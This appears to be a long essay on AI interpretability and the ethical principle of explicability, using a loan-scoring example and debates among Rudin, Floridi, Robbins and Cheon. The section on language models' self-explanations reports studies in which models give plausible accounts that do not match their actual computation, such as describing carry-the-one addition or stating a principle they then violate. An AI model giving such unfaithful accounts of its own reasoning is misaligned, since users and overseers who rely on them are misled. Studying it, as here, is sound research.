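A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different decision. Without the missed payment, the refused applicant's score at the first bank would have been 20 + 20 − 20 = 20, and she would have got the loan. She can understand this explanation without knowing what a weight is.

There are always other counterfactuals. With the missed payment still on her record, the applicant would also have reached 20 with an income of 70,000 euros, with a debt ratio of 0.125, or with an income of 50,000 euros and a debt ratio of 0.25. All of these are true, and the bank decides which to put in the letter. If it mentions only the missed payment, she learns why she failed but gets no help for next time, because she can't undo it. Zhong makes the general point that a specialist may be able to trace every step of the search for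 a counterfactual and still have no evidence that the person could make the change.

The second bank's clerk was looking for a counterfactual when he resubmitted the application without the missed payment, and he didn't need access to the model's workings. Removing the missed payment raises the output to 24, removing the debts instead raises it to 20, and either change is enough. From these two queries the applicant learns something she would have got wrong from the Shapley values, and anyone who can run the model can check the answers.

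However, she cannot tell from those two queries what effect a smaller change, such as paying off half her debts, would have. The queries also apply only to the current model. If the bank retrains the model or raises the cut-off during the two years she spends clearing her debts, she may be refused again even though the counterfactual was true.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model did, and plausible to the degree that it convinces its audience. Most of this literature, including *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), takes the distinction from a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg.

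If the first bank told the refused applicant that her income was too low, the explanation would be plausible to most people but misleading. Income made the smallest of the three contributions to her score, and on the average income of 50,000 euros she would still have scored only 10. By contrast, the asthma rule described the model faithfully, but no doctor would have believed it. The rule's implausibility exposed the fault, and an explainer designed to sound sensible might have left the rule out.

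An explanation can seem convincing without reflecting anything the model has learned. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, which found that some explanation methods produced intuitively reassuring explanations for untrained models, whose parameters had not yet captured anything from the data.

Plausibility is easy to measure by asking people. Faithfulness is harder to measure because there is no readable record of what a complex model did to compare with the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as deleting the words an explanation cites and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their results can vary between tasks and models. A seller who reports that an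 explanation method is faithful should also report which test it passed.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018, reposted 2026) contrasts introspective explanations with post hoc rationalisations. An introspective explanation uses information from the process that made the decision, in a form people can still understand. A post hoc rationalisation comes from outside that process, for instance from a program that has seen only inputs and outputs. Many explanations will fit any one decision, just as many curves pass through a single point, but only one matches the process behind it. Sheh and Monteath allow for cases in between. Circuit tracing is presumably one of them, since it uses a stand-in network but also involves experiments on the real one.

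Sheh and Monteath argue that different uses call for different kinds of explanation. Engineers correcting a fault need introspective explanations, and so do people who must predict how a critical system will behave or hold someone accountable for it. The owner of a service robot who asks about a surprising detour may need only an account that fits the robot's behaviour. In that case, Sheh and Monteath would even prefer an explanation that the owner is likely to accept, rather than the true one.

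That advice would be dangerous in a bank, where the manager may think of a refusal letter as part of the customer's experience while the applicant treats it as grounds for an appeal. Sheh and Monteath concede that the recipient may be unable to tell which kind of explanation she has been given.

They also observe that nearly all methods explain how a trained model uses its inputs, but not how it came to use them that way. If a military robot mistakes a turtle for a weapon, the people in charge will want to know which parts of the picture led to the mistake and what in the robot's training caused it. Knowing the cause in training may help them predict the robot's next mistakes.

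### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of the black box's behaviour. Some of her premises are stronger than others.

She first claims that such explanations must be wrong somewhere. If the second model matched the black box on every input, the bank could throw the black box away and use the explanation instead. This argument is sound for stand-in models meant to cover every case, but it does not extend to everything people call an explanation. "Without the missed payment, you would have got the loan" is completely true of the second bank's model, but nobody could use it to score the next applicant.

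*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that post hoc explanations have value even though they are approximate. Scientists learn a great deal from idealised models, provided they know where the models depart from reality. The interpretable models that Rudin prefers also simplify the world they predict, so on this view they have the same defect.

The comparison leaves out that the first bank's formula makes the decisions, even though it may simplify borrowers. An applicant who finds a mistake in the formula has therefore found a mistake in her decision, whereas a mistake in a stand-in shows only that the stand-in is unreliable. It is also harder to know where a stand-in departs from the model. A physicist who ignores friction knows what she has ignored, but Sheh and Monteath note that in general the only way to discover where a post hoc rationalisation goes wrong is to keep probing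 the model.

An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Rudin argues that if people can't tell which explanations are wrong, they can trust neither the explanations nor the model. This is too strict as a general rule, since people sensibly rely on many sources that are right nine times out of ten. But an average rate of agreement can be badly misleading. Suppose the second bank refuses 100 of every 1,000 applicants. A stand-in that approved everybody would agree with the bank's model in 90 per cent of cases, but it would be wrong about all 100 people who were owed an explanation.

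Hatherley and colleagues reply that human experts also give reasons that do not match how they reached their judgments, and people still rely on those reasons. This is true, but it may only show that people trust experts too much. People can also question a loan officer about a case the explanation did not mention, which they cannot do with a printed list of contributions.

Even a stand-in that predicts the black box's outputs almost perfectly may use different inputs. Rudin's example is again COMPAS, a risk tool used in US courts. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so race can help to predict the scores whether or not COMPAS uses it. Rudin proposes calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

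Changing the name would prevent some confusion without making the results unimportant. A defendant who asks what the tool did with her record needs to know what went into the calculation. A regulator may have good reason to care that scores differ by race even if race was never an input. The mistake is to give the defendant an answer to the regulator's question.

An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced an image classifier. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the photograph influenced the classifier but not how it used them, and developers who publish only the map for the correct label hide this problem.

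Hatherley and colleagues argue that partial information can be useful, citing a study in which radiologists with access to saliency maps were better at following the system when it was right and overruling it when it was wrong. This benefit does not depend on the map being a full account of the network's reasoning. However, the radiologists could also examine the X-ray themselves, while an applicant reading a refusal letter has no comparable independent check.

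A further premise is that black boxes are hard to combine with outside information. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to account for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. They could learn it from a published list of inputs, but to decide how much weight to add, they would also need to know what the score already reflects. Adding an explanation gives the court a second model that may be faulty, so people troubleshooting the system have to examine both.

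Among the defenders, Hatherley and colleagues take up Theunissen and Browning's suggestion that hospitals combine post hoc explanations with "institutional" ones, which cover who designed the system, what they did to avoid bias and how they worked with its future users. Doctors could add what they know about the system's reliability and weak points. This added information doesn't show how the model handled a particular patient's case, but it can help a doctor justify relying on the model or overruling it.

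Rudin's argument depends largely on the premise that an interpretable model would perform about as well as the black box. Where that is true, much of the defence of explaining black boxes doesn't answer her, because its defenders mainly show that a black box with an explanation is better than one without, while she compares it with a model that doesn't need one. Where no interpretable model performs as well, as is often the case with images and nearly always with language, her alternative is not available, and people have to decide whether an imperfect explanation is better than none. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had yet to find a high-stakes application that required a complete black box, a position that language models have since made harder to maintain.

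### Language models' explanations of themselves

If a user asks a language model why it gave an answer, it will produce a fluent explanation of its own. Because the model learned to write from human text, its reasons tend to be plausible whether or not they are faithful to how it produced the answer.

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation of its answer with the computation that produced the answer. In circuit-tracing research from 2025, Anthropic's team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the team asked how it had got the answer, Haiku instead described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

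Tracing is too slow for routine use, so most tests treat the model as a black box. In one common test, researchers add a cue to the question, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C but doesn't mention the remark in its explanation, the explanation has left out something that drove the answer. Several groups ran such tests between 2023 and 2025. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object that newer models follow these cues less and less often, so the test has little to detect. A model that ignores the remark might still explain its ordinary answers badly.

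They proposed a different test, based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help people to predict what the model will do next. A model reads a description of, say, a heart patient, gives a diagnosis and explains it. A second model, the predictor, then has to guess what the first will answer about a similar patient, once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

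(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, it has gained 9 of the 30 percentage points available, so the result is 30 per cent.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. In most of the datasets, the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Every model's explanations helped the five predictors guess more accurately, achieving between 11 and 37 per cent of the possible improvement. The results were best on diabetes cases and worst on moral dilemmas.

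Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving it into four women. It chose to continue, explaining that its principle was not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, so anyone who had relied on this reasonable principle would have predicted the wrong choice. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

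An explanation might help a predictor because it is sensible, not because the model has special knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations produced 35.9 per cent of the possible improvement, compared with 31.7 per cent for the substitutes. In the other families, the substitutes scored between 1.7 and 3 points lower. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged access to their own workings. The gap is consistent but small, and most of the benefit came from information that an outsider could have supplied.

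The effect of model size is less clear. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer would change, and then checked whether it did. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. This trend must soon level off, because at that rate a model that succeeded half the time would reach 100 per cent after little more than four doublings. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations tended to improve with size in both families of open models they tested, but saw no clear trend among the proprietary ones.

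The tests also measure slightly different things. A larger model may succeed at the editing task because it knows better which words in the question would matter to any competent reader. Larger models' edits did overlap more with the words that people had marked as important. This success is useful, but it is weak evidence that the model has observed its own reasoning.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether existing tests suit self-explanations at all. One reason is that a language model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice. Another is that asking for an explanation can make its answers less accurate. Mayne and colleagues measured the effect of inconsistent answers for two of their models. For Qwen3-32B, inconsistency would have limited even a perfect predictor to 78 per cent of the possible improvement, and the explanations achieved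 36 per cent. Inconsistency therefore accounts for some of the shortfall, but less than half.

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tested stated reasons by supplying what the model said was missing, with mixed results. Rastogi gave six open models (3 to 14 billion parameters) questions with several possible answers and a short profile of each answer. The models chose one answer, named another they had ruled out, and said what its profile lacked. Rastogi then added the missing fact to that profile and asked again. As a control, he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead.

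In one case, Llama 3.1 8B ruled out a film, giving as its reason that the film's profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a sentence, taken from another film's profile, that gave 2010 as the year the director died. The model switched to that film and cited the new sentence. Adding an irrelevant sentence made no difference, so the stated reason evidently mattered in this case.

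Across 387 questions to three of the models, the missing fact changed the choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did. When only one of the two changed the choice, it was the fact about 3.6 times as often as the sentence. But the effect was not statistically reliable with the three other models, or when the first three had six options instead of four. The clearest result, which was unrelated to the reasons, was that with six options the same irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi attached it to the answer the model had ruled out than to one the model had not mentioned.

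These are small models, and larger ones may do better. But some of their explanations failed a much simpler check. In a pilot with three models, about 32 per cent of the specific complaints were that a profile lacked a fact it actually contained.

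## Explicability: the ethical principle and its critics

Explicability is the ethical principle that AI systems should be understandable and that someone should answer for them. For example, the bank may truthfully tell the refused applicant that its model counted a missed payment against her. If she never missed one, she needs that explanation, but she also needs to know who is responsible for the mistake and who can correct it. The best-known version of the principle comes from AI4People, a project launched in February 2018 with a committee of 12 experts under the philosopher Luciano Floridi.

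### From 47 principles to five

By 2018, many organisations had published lists of ethical principles for AI. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) set out to combine the existing lists instead of adding another. One danger of having so many lists, according to *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019), is that organisations can shop around for the one that suits them.

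The committee compared six documents: the Asilomar AI Principles, the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI, a draft by the engineers' association IEEE, a statement by the European Commission's ethics advisers, a report by a House of Lords committee, and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, academics and civil society groups. All six were recent, dealt with society as a whole, and came from reputable bodies of at least national scope. The committee counted 47 principles in them, after leaving out five of Asilomar's 23, which concerned research practice, and all but three of the Partnership's eight tenets.

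Most of the 47 principles fitted under four that medical ethicists already used, following Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. These are beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (respecting people's own decisions) and justice (distributing benefits and burdens fairly). Privacy, for instance, went under non-maleficence, and biased training data under justice. Autonomy had to be broadened somewhat, from mostly meaning that patients decide about their own treatment to also meaning that people choose which decisions to hand over to a machine and can take them back.

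Floridi and colleagues found one demand that the medical principles did not cover. They report that all six documents refer to the need to understand how AI makes decisions and to hold someone to account for them, though in different terms, including "transparency", "accountability" and "intelligibility". The documents match less closely than the five principles suggest. The 2018 paper gives the European advisers' term as "accountability", but the 2019 paper gives it as "transparency". Both papers leave the Montreal Declaration out of their lists of terms.

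The committee called the extra principle explicability and divided it into two parts: intelligibility, which answers "how does it work?", and accountability, which answers "who is responsible for the way it works?" At the first bank, the loan formula answers the first question. The people responsible are the managers who set the cut-off at 20, the developers who chose the training records, and whoever approved the formula without noticing that it grants loans to people earning 1,000 euros a year.

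Floridi and Cowls add that a system should be intelligible both to experts, such as engineers, and to non-experts, such as patients and customers. They say that people could be either the doctor who prescribes AI or the patient who receives it, depending on the circumstances and on who they are. A small group of people develops technology that changes the lives of almost everyone else, and often only experts can understand how it works, if anyone can.

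The committee also recommended that people should be able to get "a factual, direct, and clear explanation of the decision-making process" when a system makes "socially significant decisions". Courts should be able to examine such decisions, if necessary by ordering companies to disclose commercial secrets. Where disclosure would be too dangerous, Floridi and colleagues suggest tools such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A bank might use one to prove that it applied the same model to every applicant. This would help a court hold the bank to account, but applicants would learn nothing more about how the model works.

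### Two other meanings of the word

*The Next Generation of Medical Decision Support* (Bruckert, Finzel and Schmid, 2020) uses "explicability" in a weaker sense, to mean that something can potentially be explained. Explicability in this sense is a basis for explainability. Setting out the facts about a model is part of explaining it, but is not enough to make anyone understand it. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) summarises this sense as making a model's properties inspectable. If the second bank gave a specialist access to its files, its model would be explicable in this sense before she had understood any of it. The definition also does not cover who is responsible.

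In robot planning, the word describes behaviour. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, define explicability as how close a robot's plan is to what an observer expects, given a known goal. In their example, an observer expects a robot to go straight across a grid to its goal, but the robot is better off taking a detour because its arm might hit a wall. The detour is inexplicable to anyone who doesn't know about the arm.

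*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) mentions one way to measure explicability in this sense, which is to compare the cost of the robot's plan with the cost of the plan the observer expects. If the direct route takes four moves and the detour takes six, the difference is two. The robot can reduce the difference by taking the direct route or by telling the observer about the arm so that she expects the detour.

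Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish explicability from legibility and predictability. A plan is legible if the robot's movements reveal which of several goals it is pursuing, and predictable if the observer can tell from its first moves how it will continue. If two routes are equally short, both are explicable, but the observer can't predict which one the robot will take. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) treats all three as kinds of "interpretable behavior", although none of them requires anyone to examine the robot's model.

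The planning sense can conflict with the ethical one. A loan officer who believes that foreigners are bad borrowers would expect a model to reject every foreign applicant. If it did, its behaviour would be explicable to him in the planning sense. The ethical principle is supposed to help people discover and challenge such a model. From here on, "explicability" has its ethical meaning again.

### Why the other principles might depend on it

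Floridi and colleagues argue that explicability lets people follow the other four principles. They base this on premises about benefit and harm, delegation, and responsibility.

The first premise is that AI can be beneficent and non-maleficent only if people can understand what good or harm it is doing, and in which ways. People can measure some of this without looking inside a model. A bank can count how many borrowers default, but it never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid, so its records contain little evidence of the harm of rejecting them. The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk also appeared accurate on past records. In both cases, someone who understood how the model reached its outputs could suspect a harm that the results did not reveal.

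The second premise concerns autonomy. People who decide whether to delegate a decision to an AI need to know how it would act in their place. For this, they mainly need to know how the system behaves. A pilot who switches on the autopilot needs to know what it does in bad weather and when to take over, but not how its software calculates the course. Thorough testing could show much of this even if the system were a black box.

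The third premise is that AI can be just only if the people and organisations behind it are accountable when something goes wrong, and that this accountability requires some understanding of why it went wrong. Deciding whether the developer, the bank or an individual employee was at fault does require that understanding. But Floridi and colleagues also recommend borrowing from a principle of Roman law that whoever benefits from a situation must also bear its disadvantages. Under such a rule, the second bank would have to compensate an applicant it had wronged even if nobody worked out why its model refused her.

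In the 2019 version, Floridi and Cowls limit the third premise to "serious" negative outcomes and ask for "adequate" understanding instead of "some". These changes make the premise more plausible for a wrongful prison sentence than for a bad film recommendation, but they leave open what counts as adequate understanding.

The argument is right that people can't apply the four principles to a system they know nothing about. It is weaker as an argument for explaining individual outputs, because its premises require different kinds of knowledge. People need to know a system's effects to judge harm, and its behaviour and limits to delegate to it. They regularly need to know the causes of a particular outcome only when they assign blame.

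### Whether proven reliability is enough

Doctors may not need to know how a system works if testing can show what it does and when it fails. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) opposes the view that, to be trusted, a diagnostic system must be able to justify its recommendations as well as be accurate. People who hold that view want the system, or the expert using it, to show how a recommendation follows from causal knowledge and the principles of medicine.

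Cheon reports that London considers it a mistake to put explanation before reliability. London's example is a pill that trials have shown to be safe and effective. Doctors who know when to prescribe it can use it without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin, for instance, for about 70 years before scientists discovered how it relieves pain. By the same reasoning, a hospital that rejected the most accurate diagnostic system because it was a black box would put patients at risk for the sake of an explanation.

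The strength of the comparison depends on the evidence of reliability. In a drug trial, researchers usually assign patients at random to receive the drug or not and compare the results, but developers often test a model only on past records. The pneumonia model would have passed such a test despite its asthma rule. A trial in which doctors acted on the model's advice might have exposed the problem, though it might also have harmed some patients. The argument therefore supports using a black box that has done well in realistic trials, but not one that has done well only on past records.

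*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* defends interpretability on the grounds that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and argues that designers should take this preference seriously. That makes practical sense, since an accurate system helps nobody if doctors ignore it. But if the preference comes only from unfamiliarity, training doctors might be better than giving them a less accurate system.

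Cheon objects to the comparison itself, because trust is more than reliance. People who trust someone can be betrayed, not just disappointed as they are when a machine they rely on fails. Drawing on the philosophers Annette Baier and Karen Jones, Cheon describes trustworthy people as both competent and responsive, meaning that they treat the fact that others are counting on them as a reason to act accordingly.

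A pill can be competent, in that it works, but it can't be responsive. People who trust a pill are really trusting the companies, regulators and doctors behind it, and they can do so without knowing how it works if the system for testing drugs is sound. Applicants for loans or jobs also expect a fair procedure. Cheon argues that reliability can't make an opaque model trustworthy, because nobody can tell what its decisions are based on or whether they are justified.

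This is a good reason not to treat loans like pills. A model that uses applicants' birthplaces might predict defaults very reliably, but a refused applicant would have grounds to complain even if the prediction were correct. But Cheon underestimates how much people can learn about fairness without explaining a model. An auditor could compare approval and error rates for different groups, or resubmit applications with only the birthplace changed. Such tests might reveal discrimination, but they would not give each applicant the reasons for her refusal.

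Whether an AI system must be explainable may also depend on how autonomously it acts. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews the arguments on both sides in medicine and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI tool that lacks explainability.

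### Robbins's objection and his catch

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on the system that makes it. He expects his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but he doesn't mind if she can't say why she suddenly started dancing. It would be odd to conclude that children in general must be explicable. Likewise, refusing a loan requires an explanation because of its effect on the applicant, whether a loan officer or a neural network makes the decision.

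Floridi and colleagues had already limited their recommendation to systems that make socially significant decisions. Robbins replies that spelling out such a limit just means listing the decisions that need explanations, and that the resulting principle has nothing to do with AI. He is right that human decisions can require explanations too. But a bank that replaces its loan officers with a neural network creates a new obstacle to explaining its decisions. A principle for AI can still be useful if it addresses that obstacle, even if the duty to explain applies to everyone.

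Robbins also fears that a general principle would rule out useful black boxes. One example is software that flags suspicious card payments, where the customer can confirm whether a payment was genuine. Another is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. He reports that the program is right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and is on average 30 seconds faster. In his view it cannot cause harm, because if it misses a cardiac arrest, the patient is no worse off than without it.

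That is true only if operators remain as alert as before. Robbins acknowledges in a footnote that they might start to assume nothing is wrong whenever the program gives no warning, and so miss cases they would otherwise have caught. He also accepts that it is very difficult to show that a system carries no risk of harm.

Cortese, Cozman and colleagues (2022), in *Should explainability be a fifth ethical principle in AI ethics?*, give the example of software that moves urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. If the software is biased against some group, the delays could harm patients in that group, even though the software seems harmless because other patients wait only a little longer. They doubt that anyone could rule out this harm without some understanding of the system.

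The "catch" in Robbins's title applies to high-risk decisions. Suppose the second bank's model could explain each refusal. To use the explanations, a loan officer would have to know which considerations were acceptable. She might accept a high ratio of debts to savings, but not the applicant's height or the skin colour of the applicant's neighbours. Robbins argues that if the bank already knows which considerations are acceptable, it can write them into an ordinary program and doesn't need machine learning. He concludes that machine learning should be kept for decisions that don't require explanations.

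He allows one exception. A model might reveal a consideration that nobody had thought of, such as a link between eye colour and a disease. Researchers could then test the link and, if it held up, add it to an ordinary program. Machine learning would have contributed to the discovery but would not make the decisions.

The catch depends on the assumption that someone who knows which considerations are acceptable also knows how much each should count. The first bank's managers could have named income, debt ratio and missed payments as acceptable considerations without any data, but they could not have known that a missed payment should lower an applicant's score by 15 points. That number came from training, and the formula is still easy to read. Robbins contrasts opaque machine learning with rules that people write by hand, and so leaves out trained models that are readable.

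People may also recognise a bad reason when they see it, even if they could not list every acceptable one beforehand. A doctor would object to the asthma rule at once, but probably would not have thought to prohibit it in advance. The catch is a more convincing objection when a bank trains a black box on a few approved inputs and then pays for software to explain it, although a simple formula would have predicted just as well.

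### Whether four principles are enough

Cortese and colleagues agree that explainability is important but deny that it is an ethical principle. They use "explainability" where Floridi's group uses "explicability". For Beauchamp and Childress, a principle is a general norm that guides conduct and supports more specific norms. "Do no harm" is such a norm. If someone says a system should be explainable, it makes sense to ask why, and the answer will refer to one of the other principles.

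Critics who deny that explicability is a principle in its own right find support in its defenders' argument that it enables the other principles. If explicability matters because people need it to follow those principles, its importance depends on theirs. Floridi himself had taken a similar view of transparency in earlier work with Matteo Turilli, calling it "a pro-ethical condition" and not a principle in itself.

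Cortese and colleagues then consider the four principles one by one. Respect for autonomy already requires informed consent, which patients can't give unless they receive and understand the relevant information. Justice requires treating equal cases equally, which nobody can verify without some insight into how a system decides. Non-maleficence forbids exposing people to undue risks, so a system's users must know roughly how it could go wrong.

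Beneficence is more difficult because it can count against explainability. If a black box diagnoses patients more accurately than a readable model, a hospital may have to choose between better diagnoses and better explanations. Cortese and colleagues argue that this apparent conflict between two independent principles is really between beneficence and one of the other three, such as the patient's autonomy. In their view, explainability matters only because that other principle requires it.

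Their test case is an opaque system that controls traffic lights. They ask whether its opacity would be an ethical reason not to use it if it shortened journeys and had no serious drawbacks. They call this a hard question, but they take the case to show that explainability is not always required. In their view, it is wrong to reject an algorithm for being unexplainable unless one of the four principles supports the objection.

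In practice, Cortese and colleagues would ask for explanations in most of the cases where Floridi's group would, because they also think that people usually can't establish that a system is harmless and fair without explaining it to some extent. The disagreement matters mainly for systems like the traffic lights, where other evidence already shows that nothing is wrong.

*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, published in *Medicine, Health Care and Philosophy* in 2023, replies that these critics expect too much of a principle. Beauchamp and Childress originally placed their principles at a middle level, between general moral theories and practical decisions. People who disagreed about the foundations of ethics could still agree on these principles. Beauchamp and Childress later derived them from a "common morality" that everyone supposedly shares,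 but the paper argues that the older conception is still legitimate.

On that conception, explicability can be a principle even though it serves the other four. The paper argues that all plausible moral theories would support it, because professionals can be responsible for harm or injustice only if they understand what they are working with. It adds that they would be reckless to use tools they knew they could not understand. The paper compares explicability with the "mutuality principle", which Joseph DeMarco proposed in 2005 for cases where the four principles conflict. DeMarco's principle is about the other principles but does not follow from them, and it requires people to look for ways to promote all the basic moral values together.

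This reply shows that a principle can be subordinate to others and still be a principle. But the comparison with mutuality helps little, since mutuality was itself a proposed addition to the four principles. The charge of recklessness also goes too far, because doctors who prescribed aspirin before anyone knew its mechanism had good evidence of its effects. To avoid condemning these doctors, a defender of explicability would have to say that knowing a tool's effects and limits can count as understanding it, which would concede much of London's argument.

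*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* also considers the objection that doctors can't always explain their own decisions. If so, it seems that either much of ordinary medicine violates the principle or the principle holds machines to a higher standard than people. The paper answers that a doctor's social environment can explain her decisions even when she can't, because she has absorbed professional norms that others can examine. People also influence an AI model, for instance by labelling its training data, but its outputs are not reliably connected to shared norms in the same way.

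This difference is real but limited. Professional norms may explain why doctors generally admit patients with certain symptoms, but they may not explain why one doctor sent a particular patient home on a busy night. The patient would have to rely on the doctor's own account, which may be plausible without being faithful to their actual reasoning.

Michele Loi and colleagues, cited in the 2023 paper, would add three principles to the original four rather than one: control, transparency and accountability. Their list usefully separates the two parts of explicability, so an organisation can't claim to have met the whole principle by publishing an explanation while nobody takes responsibility.

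The combined principle has nevertheless been influential. The European Commission's expert group adopted explicability as one of its four principles in 2019. In medical law, *Ethical-legal implications of AI-powered healthcare in critical perspective*, a 2025 paper, still presents it as a necessary addition to the four principles of bioethics. The paper treats both parts of the principle, including the question of who is responsible, as senses of "intelligibility", and so loses the distinction Floridi's group wanted to make.

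### Who is owed an explanation, and when other duties outweigh it

Robbins thinks the principle requires explanations for the domain user, not the decision subject. In his view, its purpose is to preserve "meaningful human control", an idea from debates about autonomous weapons. He takes it to mean that a person can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule an algorithm's decision. A doctor with the right training can use a heat map of a brain scan to assess a diagnosis, but the patient probably can't.

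Robbins makes the same point about loans. An applicant who learns that a high debt-to-income ratio counted against her still doesn't know whether it was high enough to justify a refusal. Only someone who knows about lending can judge that. Robbins accepts that she may be entitled to the information for other reasons, such as being able to contest a mistake or improve her chances next time. He denies only that telling her gives anyone meaningful control over the decision.

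Cheon replies that control is not the only purpose of explicability, because decision subjects also need to know whether their trust in a system is warranted. Cheon also argues that an explanation can be necessary without being sufficient. The applicant may need further information and background knowledge as well before she can judge the refusal.

The applicant can also check her own financial details better than the loan officer can. Suppose the first bank refused her because it recorded a debt ratio of 0.5, but she had already repaid most of her debts and her true ratio was 0.1. With her income of 40,000 euros and one missed payment, her score should have been 20 + 20 − 4 − 15 = 21, which is enough for the loan. If the bank explains the decision only to the officer, who knows whether a ratio of 0.5 is a good reason to refuse someone, the mistake may go unnoticed because the applicant,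 who would recognize it, doesn't see the explanation.

Cheon concludes that domain users and decision subjects are both owed an explanation, for different reasons. Domain users need one to make their own informed decisions instead of simply accepting an output. Decision subjects need one so that their trust is warranted, not just increased. A bank may profit if applicants trust its model, but that gives it no moral duty to explain anything, and a reassuring explanation of an unfair model would make matters worse.

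Floridi's group did not specify how binding the principle was. Cheon proposes treating it as a prima facie duty, one that people must fulfil unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. Ethicists usually treat the four principles of bioethics the same way. The duty applies only in morally significant situations, and Cheon focuses on systems that assess people in ways that affect their lives. A program that plays Go is therefore exempt, as Robbins wanted.

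Several parties share the duty. It falls most directly on developers, because only they can make a model explicable. Organisations that order a system must ask for an explicable one, and regulators must make sure they get it. The second bank could not excuse itself by saying its supplier had delivered a black box.

Other duties can outweigh the duty of explicability. A hospital may be justified in using an opaque diagnostic system if it is more accurate and mistakes would be serious. In an emergency, there may be no time to produce an explanation. A detailed explanation of a hiring decision might reveal sensitive information about an applicant. Cheon adds that explicability can conflict with fairness, because simple models may rely on inputs that are closely correlated with race or gender.

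The last example is doubtful. A black box trained on the same data can rely on the same correlations, and its opacity would make them harder to notice. If a readable model turns out to use postcodes as a substitute for race, the bank can remove the postcodes or change the model. The unfairness is a reason to correct the model, but not to make it less explicable.

Cheon comes close to London's position on medical diagnosis by allowing accuracy to outweigh explicability. But London would require a hospital to show only that its system works, while Cheon's prima facie duty also requires it to show that it could not have achieved similar results with a more explicable system. The second bank would have trouble showing this, since it has only three inputs and the first bank manages with a formula.

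Cheon also says that a trade-off is legitimate only if the people it affects accept or consent to it, but leaves open how to resolve conflicts between duties in practice. Meaningful consent is hard for a bank to obtain, because an applicant who needs a loan may have little choice but to agree. It also requires some disclosure. Patients could not meaningfully agree to an opaque diagnostic system unless the hospital told them how accurate it was, how it compared with the alternatives, and what nobody could explain to them afterwards.

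## When a system has one property without the others

A bank that calls its loan model interpretable may want customers to conclude that the model is also explainable and explicable. That follows only if interpretability implies the other two properties, and one interpretable system that lacks either of them is enough to show that it doesn't.

### A simple score kept secret

Suppose the first bank hides its loan formula from applicants. The formula is still highly interpretable to the bank's staff, who can work out any score by hand. The refused applicant can't examine it, so for her it is a black box. Interpretability requires both a readable model and a reader who has access to it.

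The system is still explainable to her, because explainability requires only that an explanation can be given, and the bank has chosen not to give one. A loan officer could tell her in a minute that she scored 5, needed 20 and lost 15 points for a missed payment. The dispute over Schufa's earlier score, which ntv reported in October 2026, is also about what a company must tell people, not about whether anyone could explain the calculation.

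Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, would not call the formula explainable on its own. They require the system's output to come with an automatically generated text or display that has the form of an explanation. They point out that a list of weights will probably mean nothing to a layperson. The formula would meet their requirement if the bank added software that turned the weights into a letter, but not if a loan officer wrote the same letter without software.

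The secret score is not explicable, because the applicant can neither understand the refusal nor check it. Even if a manager is accountable within the bank for the formula, the applicant has nothing specific to complain about.

### The same score published, with nobody responsible

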